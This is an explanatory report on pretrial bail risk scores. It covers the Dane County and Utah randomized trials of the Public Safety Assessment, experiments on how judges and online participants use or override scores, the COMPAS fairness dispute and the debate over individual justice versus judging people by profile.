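Dane County, which includes Madison, had about 542,000 residents in 2018. Its Community Justice Council became interested in risk tools partly because of racial disparities. About 5% of residents were Black, but local campaigners said that Black people made up 48% of those incarcerated (Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the trial's interim report). The county adopted the PSA in 2017 with the older kind of local table, which can recommend cash bail, and asked the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School to test it.

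From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the commissioner a printout of the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal record they were based on. For odd-numbered cases, nobody at the hearing saw the printout. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into one group. The researchers followed each case for two years.

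Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers also know what the tool would have recommended when the commissioner did not see them.

Commissioners had other information in both groups. They read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the arrested person's job, family and time in the area. The prosecutor could add details about the arrest or the person's record.

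At about the same time, the county also shortened the wait for a first hearing, sent more text reminders about court dates and replaced some arrests with citations. A comparison of the years before and after 2017 would have combined the effects of these changes with that of the PSA. The trial avoids this problem because the changes applied to both groups.

### How often commissioners followed the recommendation

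The table shows decisions about 1,891 people at their first arrest during the trial's first year. The counts come from a draft by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Commissioner's decision | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without printout: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Without printout: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
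| With printout: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| With printout: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

When commissioners saw the printout, 716 of 948 decisions (75.5%) matched the tool's recommendation, compared with 659 of 943 (69.9%) when they did not. More than nine-tenths of the agreement would therefore have happened without the printout, presumably because commissioners considered many of the same facts that the tool uses.

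Under the same assumption as before, putting these figures (*s* = 0.699 and adherence = 0.755) into the earlier formula for adherence gives *d* = 0.19, so the recommendation changed about a fifth of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it.

Commissioners rejected recommendations of cash bail much more often than recommendations of a signature bond. They rejected 57% of cash-bail recommendations without the printout and 48% with it, compared with 15% and 11% of signature-bond recommendations. The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of people. Commissioners required it from only about 25%, with or without the printout, although seeing the recommendation changed which people had to pay.

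The printout may have affected decisions about men and women differently, although its formula does not use sex. The share of women who received a signature bond was 79% without the printout and 84% with it, while for men it was 74% and 72%. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and only about a fifth of the group were women. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

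The clearest change Greiner and colleagues found was that the type and amount of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout. A score can thus make decisions more consistent even if commissioners often reject its recommendation, though this doesn't necessarily make the decisions more accurate.

### No change in crime, missed court or time in jail

Danser and colleagues reported the final results in January 2024, which confirmed that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendation. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 58% received a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%. Bail above $500 rose from 23% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance.

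These changes had no detectable effect, helpful or harmful, on outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in new violence, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. The county had hoped to improve at least some of these.

One explanation from Danser and colleagues is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, and the results for new crime and new violence were similar. Following such scores more closely would not make a commissioner much better at choosing whom to release.

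Danser and colleagues' other explanation is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. It can prevent an offence only if the person would commit it when released on a signature bond but not when required to pay. They estimate that about 5% of people fit this description and that the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

The 5% estimate implies that the printout could hardly have reduced crime. At a score of 5, the printout led commissioners to require cash from 13 more people in every 100. If bail deters 5% of those 13, it prevents less than one offence per 100 people with that score, which would be very hard to detect.

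A more accurate risk score would not solve this problem. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that a risk score predicts only what a person will do if released without bail. Someone whom bail would deter can have the same score as someone who would offend regardless. To choose between a signature bond and cash bail, a commissioner needs to know how bail would change the person's behaviour, which the PSA does not estimate.

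Both explanations are the researchers' best guesses. The 5% figure is especially uncertain because nobody can observe how the same person would behave after each decision, so it depends on a statistical model. But if it is roughly right, the lack of any effect on crime is weak evidence of how well commissioners used the scores, because even perfect use would have produced almost the same crime rate.

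### Whether the printout reduced mistakes

Another way to evaluate the printout is to count mistaken decisions. The published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new offence. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended after a signature bond.

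The selective labels problem hides the number of false positives, but the trial can still show whether that number changed. Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble after a signature bond. Each of these people either receives a signature bond or becomes a false positive, so:

change in false positives = −(change in signature bonds with no new offence)

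Imai and colleagues published the trial's counts in 2022. Without the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new offence. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did, so false positives fell by about 0.7 percentage points. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%.

Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or within groups defined by race or sex. Among cases in which the tool recommended cash bail, they also found no clear sign that the recommendations commissioners rejected were the mistaken ones.

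### The tool without a commissioner

The tool never decided alone in Dane County, but the trial data put limits on how well it would have done. Comparing it with human decisions depends only on the cases where the two disagreed. In the group without the printout, the tool recommended cash bail for 195 people who received a signature bond, and a signature bond for 89 people who had to pay cash bail.

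The researchers know how the 195 behaved after a signature bond, but not how the 89 would have behaved. In the worst case for the commissioners, none of the 89 would have committed a new offence. Even then, the tool would produce more false positives than the commissioners did if fewer than 106 of the 195 (54%) committed a new offence. Among everyone with a signature bond in that group, about 30% did.

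Ben-Michael and colleagues refined this reasoning and found that the tool alone would produce substantially more false positives than the commissioners. In the 2024 draft, the tool alone also made significantly more total mistakes about missed court dates and new violence. For new crime of any kind, the published article reports a clear difference in total mistakes only for non-white people.

Whether the commissioners did better than the tool alone also depends on how bad each mistake is. The results favour the commissioners if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new offence. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better, whether the two mistakes were weighted equally or the new offence was treated as worse.

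The researchers also searched for a rule about when to show commissioners the printout. The best rule they found would show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag. Compared with never showing the printout, this would have cut the share of mistaken decisions by only about one percentage point.

In the same article, the researchers gave Llama 3, an old open-source language model, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 also produced many more false positives than the commissioners did. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. It is also a poor test of what a language model could add, because Llama 3 did not see the police officer's account or hear the lawyers.

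### Why the results seem to conflict

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than a tool, while in Dane County the tool did worse than the commissioners. Both results can be true because Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations at the county's own cutoff, which was stricter than the commissioners' practice.

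The invented example below has 1,000 defendants, of whom 280 would commit a new offence after a signature bond. The commissioner requires cash bail from 250 people, of whom 80 would offend. The tool recommends cash bail for 360, of whom 125 would offend. Of the 250 people with the highest scores, 95 would offend.

| Who decides | Cash bail | False positives | False negatives | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
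| Commissioner | 250 | 170 | 200 | 370 |
| Tool at its own cutoff | 360 | 235 | 155 | 390 |
| Tool at the commissioner's rate | 250 | 155 | 185 | 340 |

The tool ranks people better than the commissioner does, but makes more mistakes at its own cutoff. A researcher using the Dane County method would favour the commissioner, while one using the method of Angelova and colleagues would favour the tool. A court could benefit from the better ranking by changing the cutoff.

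Counting all mistakes equally also favours lenient decisions. In Dane County, never requiring cash bail would have led to fewer mistakes than the commissioners made, unless more than half of the people they required to pay would have offended if released on a signature bond. The tool may therefore have performed poorly mostly because it was strict.

The difference in cutoffs is probably only part of the explanation. Dane County's commissioners could hear from both lawyers, which the judges in the other city rarely did. They may have learned things that made them better at ranking people. The comparison of recommendations cannot settle this, because it does not hold the rate of cash bail constant.

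### How far the results apply

The trial involved one county and few commissioners, so its results may reflect those commissioners' habits. A large number of cases cannot fully make up for this. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to a tool in different ways, to see how this would change the estimated effect.

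The same commissioners decided cases with and without the printout. If they learned from the printouts which facts the PSA counts, they may have begun to use those facts in cases without a printout too. The trial would then underestimate the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this did not happen and cite earlier evidence consistent with that assumption.

They also assume that the printout could affect a defendant's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. This is not certain, because the lawyers could see the recommendation and might mention it at the hearing. A defendant who hears that a tool rated him as dangerous might react to that as well as to the bail.

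The analyses of mistakes use only each person's first arrest in the trial, and most cover only about 40% of the cases. Repeat arrests are hard to include because an earlier decision may affect who gets arrested again. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this problem and applies it to the trial.

### The trial in Utah

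The Access to Justice Lab planned similar trials elsewhere, including Polk and Linn counties in Iowa, with two years of random assignment and two years of follow-up. Its trial in four Utah counties provides the most useful comparison so far. Imai and colleagues analysed the first arrests of 9,855 people there. Utah judges made the first decision about bail from documents alone, without a hearing or argument from lawyers.

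In Utah, the judges were much stricter than the tool. They required cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not have the PSA and 46.1% when they did. The published figures imply that judges followed 20% of release recommendations when they could not see them and 28% when they could. Overall agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%, close to the 5.6-percentage-point increase in Dane County.

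The PSA therefore changed decisions by a similar amount in Dane County and Utah, but its effect on leniency differed. The share of people released without cash bail hardly changed in Dane County but rose from about 18% to 24% in Utah. The scoring formula was the same, so the large number of false positives in Dane County depends on the local table that turns scores into recommendations and on how strict the local judges already are, and is not a fixed property of the PSA.

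The Utah figures also suggest that the judges' decisions and the tool's recommendations each reflected something about risk that the other did not. When the tool recommended release but the judges did not see the PSA, 9.8% of the people they released had a new offence within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who had to pay bail. Among people these judges released against the tool's recommendation, the rate was 17.4%, compared with the same 9.8%. These are raw comparisons, and bail itself may have affected behaviour. The judges may also have been using the same criminal records in more detail than a yes-or-no recommendation can reflect.

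Imai and colleagues conclude that whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how much harm a court attributes to cash bail and to new crime. The PSA made Utah's judges more lenient, so the more harm a court thinks cash bail does, the better the decisions made with the tool look.

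## Tests of changes to how people review scores

The trial in Dane County compared hearings with a score to hearings without one. Many proposed reforms keep the score but change what reviewers see, when they see it, or how easily they can depart from it. Researchers have tested only some of these changes, mostly on people recruited online.

| Proposed change | Mistake it targets | Evidence so far |
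|---|---|---|
| Score the case before reading the rest of the file | Letting vivid details displace the base rate | Online experiment |
| Show the score only when it is likely to help | Automation bias, and ignoring good advice | Mathematical model and online experiments |
| Add warnings or error rates | Automation bias | Experiments, mostly with lay people |
| Explain the score more clearly | Ignoring the score, or counting facts twice | In use in New York City without a controlled test |
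| Get judges to follow recommendations more often | Inaccurate overrides | Comparison of judges who already differ |
| Require reasons or approval, limit overrides, train reviewers | Inaccurate overrides | Proposed, or in use without a controlled test |
| Give wide discretion only to accurate reviewers | Inaccurate overrides | Proposed only |

### Scoring a case before reading the rest of the file

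A disturbing file can make a reviewer forget how rare the outcome is. Some forensic psychologists therefore recommend that assessors start with only the facts they need to calculate the score, and read the rest of the file afterwards. They hope the score will then shape the assessors' first impression.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested this with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of risk assessment. They used part of a real tool to score a fictional man sentenced to four years in prison for raping a colleague. They then learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk, including a 12% chance of a new violent or sexual offence within five years. Some also read facts that the tool does not use but that made the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. Everyone then said whether their own assessment would be the same as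 the tool's, higher or lower.

Of the people who read the extra facts before scoring, 76% departed from the score, compared with 72% of those who read them after scoring and 48% of those who never saw them. Whether people read the facts before or after scoring therefore made almost no difference. In all three groups, at least 95% of the departures were upward.

These participants knew the man's estimated risk, but most of those who read the disturbing facts raised the estimate. Nearly half of those who didn't read them also raised it, and some explained that they expected sexual reoffending to be more common. Giving reviewers a probability therefore does not prevent base-rate errors if they don't believe it.

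The study used only one case, and participants were not asked for percentages, so the results cannot show how far people moved from 12%. A quarter of the participants scored the man incorrectly, and excluding them weakened the evidence that the order makes no difference. Oberlader and Verschuere suggest that the order might matter more if reviewers also had rules about when to depart from a score and by how much, but nobody has tested that combination.

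### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

Another proposal is to withhold the score in some cases. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) explains how this could help, using a model of a judge who has a disincentive to depart from a recommendation.

The judge can make two mistakes. Let *D* be the harm of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and *R* the harm of releasing someone who commits misconduct. A judge who wants to do the least harm should release anyone whose risk is no higher than

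*D* / (*D* + *R*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. Now suppose the tool recommends detention. If the judge releases the person anyway and something goes wrong, the judge also suffers blame, *B*. The threshold falls to

*D* / (*D* + *R* + *B*)

If *D* and *R* are both 1 and *B* is 2, the new threshold is 25%. The judge now detains people whose risk is between 25% and 50%, although releasing them would do less harm. Teaching this judge to estimate risk better would not help, because the judge's estimates are already correct. In the model, a recommendation can also lead to worse decisions than no recommendation, because the judge stops acting on what they have learned about the person.

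One remedy is to have the tool recommend detention less often. Another is to have it give no recommendation in uncertain cases. If the tool gives a score instead of a recommendation, the court can hide scores near the middle of the range, which are the least informative about the right decision.

Suppose the true risk is the average of two estimates, one from the tool and one from the judge's own information. For one defendant, the tool's estimate is 60% and the judge's is 20%, so the true risk is 40%. The threshold for detention is normally 50%, so the judge should release this person. But fear of blame for defying the tool's recommendation has lowered the threshold to 25%, and the judge orders detention. If the court hides the score, the judge assumes the tool's estimate is a middling 50% and puts the risk at 35%. With no recommendation to defy, the threshold returns to 50% and the judge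 releases the defendant.

Hiding the score also causes some mistakes. If the judge's own figure were 45%, the true risk would be 52.5%, but the judge would estimate 47.5% and release the person. In the model, the benefits outweigh these mistakes if the court hides only a narrow band of scores.

In the model, judges treat a missing score as neutral. Real judges may not, since a public defender told Riley that courts sometimes hold a missing score against a defendant. A court would also need to know roughly how much its judges fear blame, which nobody has measured.

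In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice in an experiment with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated the risk of misconduct for 50 defendants. A second algorithm then took the case, the participant's estimate and the tool's score as inputs, and showed the score only if it was likely to be more accurate than the estimate. The researchers had trained this algorithm on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment.

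The table gives the average result under the reward formula that Green and Chen used. Estimates above 30% count as predictions of misconduct. The false negative rate is the share of people with misconduct for whom participants did not predict it.

| When participants saw the score | Average reward | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
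| In random cases | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the second algorithm chose to show it | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Selective advice produced a slightly higher reward than constant advice, although the tool alone did better than both, at about 0.80. Selective advice greatly reduced false positives, but participants missed more of the people who went on to commit misconduct. This may result from how the researchers trained the second algorithm. They counted the score as helpful if it was closer to the actual outcome than the participant's estimate. About 70% of the defendants had no misconduct, so even an unskilled guess of 0% will usually be closer than a well-calibrated tool's score. The algorithm may therefore have learned to withhold the score when participants' estimates were low.

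No court could use the rule in the last row of the table, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. The row shows how much accuracy would improve if a court could identify the right cases in which to show the printout. In Dane County, even the best rule would have improved accuracy only slightly.

Withholding the score in some cases might also make people defer to it more in the others. Among people who saw the score in randomly chosen cases, those who saw it less often followed it more closely. But when people saw it in every case, their own first estimates came to resemble the tool's. The tool never gave an estimate of 0%, and these people almost never did either, while people without advice did so in 10.5% of cases. A judge who uses a tool every day may therefore stop providing an independent opinion, even if the judge always decides before looking at the score.

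Selective advice has also worked in a simulated hiring task. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked participants to make 25 hiring decisions and randomly varied how the algorithm chose its recommendations. The best version aimed to influence decisions only where people were uncertain. People who used it did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone. This is unusual, since a person with an algorithm did best in only 16 of 53 studies in a review the researchers cite. An employer can eventually check how well new staff perform, but a court cannot see how the people it detained would have behaved, so it would have less data for building such a system.

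### Warnings, error rates and explanations

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows risk scores in sentencing only with written warnings about their limitations. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

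Rewriting the warnings in plain language and telling participants that the predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference. This suggests that printing an error rate beside every prediction, as Faddoul and colleagues propose, may not help much either. They have published a draft of their design but have not published a test of it.

General distrust of algorithmic advice does not help a reviewer tell false flags from true ones. Engel and Grgić-Hlača eventually made participants more sceptical by combining strong graphical warnings with feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers, but participants then became less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth.

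New York City has tried to explain its scores better, mainly because judges were ignoring them. The behavioural science organisation ideas42 interviewed 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defence lawyers before helping to design a new form, according to its report *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021). The judges tended to form an impression from the papers and then look for reasons for or against it. When asked how likely a person should be to return to court to justify release, one judge answered, "I have never thought about it that way."

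The new form, which courts have used since January 2020, starts everyone at 25 points and lists each deduction, such as 3 points for a pending case. For a total of 22, it shows that 87 out of 100 people return for every required court date. It also shows the rates for the whole scale, from 42 out of 100 for the lowest scores to 93 for the highest. The recommendation is at the bottom because many judges flip through their papers from the bottom right corner.

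No controlled test has compared this form with the old one. The city introduced a new formula at the same time, which raised the share of people recommended for release from about 35% to 88%, and state bail reform took effect that month. Goh and colleagues found signs of double counting in decisions from 2021–2023, when judges already had the new form. Listing the deductions should help judges avoid counting a fact twice, but it does not seem to have ended the problem.

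### Following recommendations more often

If most overrides are inaccurate, the obvious remedy is to reduce them. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence on this in existing differences between judges in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study from the research organisation RAND. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges' age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often they followed the tool, but the data did not explain half of the variation.

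Judges with high adherence to the tool released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low adherence, but recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial gaps in detention were smaller where adherence was higher. The researchers conclude that if the stricter judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people and narrow racial gaps without harming public safety.

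This is good evidence that the stricter judges detained many people unnecessarily, provided the two groups of judges saw similar defendants. It is weaker evidence for the tool, because the study measured adherence only when the tool recommended release. A judge who released nearly everyone without reading the recommendations would also have high adherence. Angelova and colleagues' comparison at equal release rates is a better test of whether the tool chooses the right people. Neither study shows what would happen if a court pressed reluctant judges to comply.

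Following a score more closely also does harm where the score is wrong. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, analysed 4,570 cases in which people were released without paying bail. White people with higher scores for risk of missing court missed it more often, but among Native American people, who make up about half of the county's jail population, those with higher scores missed court less often. A rule that made judges follow this score would have imposed the strictest conditions on the Native American defendants who were most likely to appear in court. The researchers advised the county to stop using the score to set release conditions.

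### Reasons, approval, limits and training

In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan point out that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations on risk assessment found in other areas of law. Courts and agencies have made some rules of their own but have rarely tested them.

Kentucky's judges must give a reason when they override a recommendation, but they still rejected most recommendations for release without money bail. Allegheny County's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a score, but they still departed from faulty ones. Neither place provides a comparison of similar reviewers with and without its rule.

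McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests that auditing only departures from the score gives reviewers another reason to follow a bad recommendation. An agency that audited a random sample of all decisions, including those that matched the score, would avoid this pressure and could also find cases where reviewers followed a score they should have questioned.

A cap on the number of overrides would work only if reviewers gave up their worst ones first, and no study in this report has tested whether they would. Instead, ideas42 suggested limiting the size of overrides by letting judges choose within a range around the score. It cites forecasting experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Such a limit might make judges more likely to use a score, but it would also prevent a large correction when, for example, the score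 is based on another person's record.

Agencies can also limit the reasons for an override. Policy Research Associates, a US research company, advises judges not to override a score because of a person's mental health or drug use, since pretrial tools predict equally well for people with and without these problems. But a tool can rank people equally well within two groups and still underestimate the risk in one of them. In Angelova and colleagues' small survey, the more accurate judges were more likely to consider mental health and drug use when deciding on money bail. Letting judges use this information to offer treatment may be safer than forbidding them to consider it.

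There is even less evidence on training. Zottola and colleagues recommend regular refresher courses on scoring and a review of cases twice a year, which could catch data errors, but they did not test whether either improves decisions. The influence of Virginia's tool declined after its early years, possibly because training ended. Researchers have tested feedback more than training, with modest results. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, combining feedback on outcomes with payment for accuracy had only a small effect, which could plausibly have been due to chance.

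### Wide discretion only for accurate reviewers

Some judges do better than the tool, so a court could let them override it freely and restrict everyone else, but identifying them would be difficult. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points above the tool's. A court would need outcomes for roughly 1,700 released defendants, or about 2,000 cases in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size in one judge's record with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The average judge there had about 610 cases in three and a half years, so the test would take more than ten years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the tool's misconduct rate is known exactly.

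Looking only at overrides makes the problem worse. The published rates imply that an average judge in that city released about 53 people against the tool's recommendation and detained about 62 against it. Because of the selective labels problem, the court can observe misconduct only among the 53 people released. If their true misconduct rate were 20%, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 9% to 31%.

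A judge could also protect a good record by detaining anyone who seemed risky, because only mistaken releases would count against the judge. Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate reduces this incentive, but the comparison depends on random assignment and extrapolation. Many courts lack even basic records. Pennington County's data, for example, did not show whether people who had to pay bail ever left jail, so Zottola and colleagues dropped 2,956 cases.

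Evaluating the reasons for overrides is more practical than evaluating individual judges. Zottola and colleagues recommend tracking how often judges override the score, for whom and why. The 62 judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made about 3,300 lenient overrides in total. If 400 of those had the same recorded reason, such as a place in a treatment programme, the court could estimate the misconduct rate of the people released for that reason to within about 4 percentage points, and compare it with the rate for other released people with the same score. It could then allow every judge to use the reasons that prove reliable. Judges would have to record more specific reasons than "flight risk", which Kentucky accepts, and reasons for detaining people against the recommendation would remain much harder to check.

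## Whether a human check answers the objection to judging people by profile

Better review could make decisions more accurate, but people also have other concerns about risk scores. Some object that the errors fall more heavily on some groups. Others think it is wrong to decide someone's liberty by profile, that is, by predicting what a person will do from how people with similar recorded traits have behaved. These objections need separate answers, because a tool could make errors at the same rate in every group and still judge each person by a profile.

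### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* made the complaint about unequal errors famous. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They treated a medium or high label as a prediction of reoffending.

| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
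|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high label (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders with a low label | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| People with a medium or high label who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high label. After adjusting for criminal history, later reoffending, age and sex, the journalists found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a label that predicted a new crime.

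Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis. It argued that a score is fair if it is equally reliable for everyone who receives it. COMPAS did well by that standard, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

The two sides were answering different questions. A defendant who would stay out of trouble has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value.

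The investigation also criticised COMPAS because only 20% of the people predicted to commit violent crimes did so. That is weaker evidence that the tool is bad, because violent crime is rare.

### Why the two standards conflict

As long as COMPAS made mistakes, no adjustment could have fully satisfied both sides, because the two groups had different base rates. Suppose a court uses a tool on 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 40% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend (its positive predictive value), and it flags 60% of the people who reoffend (its detection rate).

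In group A, 400 people reoffend and the tool flags 240 of them. If 60% of its flags are right, it must also flag 160 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 26.7%. In group B, the tool flags 120 of the 200 people who reoffend and 80 of the 800 who do not, a false positive rate of 10%.

Group A has more true flags, so it also has more false flags if flags are equally reliable in both groups. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so each of them is more likely to get one. In general, if *p* is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

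false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × detection rate

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and detection rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false flags. Chouldechova published a proof of this soon after the ProPublica investigation, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan separately proved a similar result.

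A court could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score to flag someone in group A. It would then miss more reoffenders in that group, and it would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race or sex, which may be illegal.

Removing race from the formula does not solve the problem either. The tools already leave it out, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the formulas usually include age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones.

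The base rates may be misleading because they usually count arrests or charges. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and a judge at a bail hearing has no way to work out how much.

### What overrides can change

The formula for the false positive rate applies to any set of decisions, whether a tool makes them alone or a reviewer corrects them. The table shows what two reviewers could do with the flags in the example above. Each cell gives the figure for group A, then group B.

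| Reviewer | True flags left | False flags left | Positive predictive value | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 240 / 120 | 160 / 80 | 60% / 60% | 26.7% / 10% |
| Upholds 80% of true flags and 50% of false ones in both groups | 192 / 96 | 80 / 40 | 70.6% / 70.6% | 13.3% / 5% |
| Removes 100 false flags in group A only | 240 / 120 | 60 / 80 | 80% / 60% | 10% / 10% |

The reviewer who is equally skilled in both groups spares 80 people in group A and 40 in group B. This helps those people and halves the gap between the groups' false positive rates, from 16.7 to 8.3 percentage points. But a non-reoffender in group A is still more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

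The reviewer in the last row equalises the false positive rates, but flags are then less reliable in group B. A judge who treats all remaining flags alike would needlessly detain a larger share of the people flagged in that group. The reviewer would also need extraordinary skill to remove 100 false flags without removing any true ones.

Overrides can therefore shift errors from one group to another, but they cannot make every measure equal. They may have shifted errors in the wrong direction in New York City, where judges followed recommendations for release less often when the defendant was Black. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and a judge who sees one defendant at a time is badly placed to do so, because a single case doesn't show a group's error rates.

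A court may do more good by reducing the harm that a false flag causes. In *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. A false positive rate of 26.7% is much less serious if a flag leads to an extra text message about a court date than if it leads to jail. Multnomah County's judges already limit this harm by using the PSA only to decide how closely to monitor people after release.

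### The case for individual justice

Even if a tool's errors fell equally on every group, it would still score people by what others had done. The 21-year-old accused of stealing a car has a new-arrest score of 5, but at 23 he would score 4 with the same record. He could reasonably complain that a court is treating him more strictly because other young people were arrested.

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) uses "individual justice" to mean that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea.

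Individual justice rules out deciding a case by comparing the person with others. It is easy to confuse with what computer scientists call individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly and so depends on such comparisons. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that individual fairness is compatible in principle with fairness between groups, because both can serve the same egalitarian aims.

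The strongest argument for a human check is that a person can notice a fact the formula's designers didn't anticipate, decide that it matters and give reasons. The designers decide in advance which facts count and how much, so everyone with the same entries gets the same score, however important the facts left out.

Calvin Alexander, who is nearly blind, was denied a parole hearing in Louisiana because of his moderate risk score. The state could add a question about disability to its tool, but the next prisoner might have some other unusual circumstance. No list of questions can cover them all, so if the state wants to account for such people, it needs to give someone the power to decide on grounds outside the list.

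Binns also identifies two difficulties. Courts have to reconcile individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination, since two judges who each consider a case on its merits may treat similar people differently. Human judgement may also be unevenly distributed. A defendant with a well-prepared lawyer and an attentive judge gets individual consideration, while one whose video hearing lasts three minutes may get almost none.

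### Whether judges can avoid profiles

One reply is that judges generalise too. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer makes this argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A judge who releases a defendant because he has a steady job assumes that people with steady jobs come back to court. Even a judge who goes by the defendant's own missed court dates assumes that people who missed court before are more likely to miss it again.

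A judge may know more facts than the formula uses, but these only move the defendant from one group, such as "people with a pending charge", to a smaller one, such as "people with a pending charge who look after a sick parent". The smaller group may be a better guide. However, the judge's generalisations are harder to challenge because they are usually unwritten and untested, while anyone can read the PSA's points and check how people with each score behaved.

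This reply refutes the claim that a human can predict behaviour without using profiles. The law requires a prediction at a bail hearing, so replacing the score with a judge would replace one profile with another. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to detain people because of what similar people did should object to all detention based on predictions, whether a judge or an algorithm makes them.

The reply does not work for decisions about what someone deserves. A sentence is supposed to reflect what the defendant did, and other people's reoffending is irrelevant to that. The objection to profiles is therefore stronger when a score affects the length of a sentence than when it affects bail.

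A hearing also gives people a chance to respond to their scores. A formula that counts missed court dates gives the same points to a defendant who fled and one who was in hospital. The second defendant can tell a judge why he missed court, and many people would say he is entitled to do so even if such explanations rarely improve predictions. But his explanation helps him only if the judge listens and has the power to act on it.

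Ignoring a person's group can also be unfair. A tool that leaves out sex judges women by a profile drawn largely from men. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that such tools can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. He concludes that none justifies a general right to a human decision and instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

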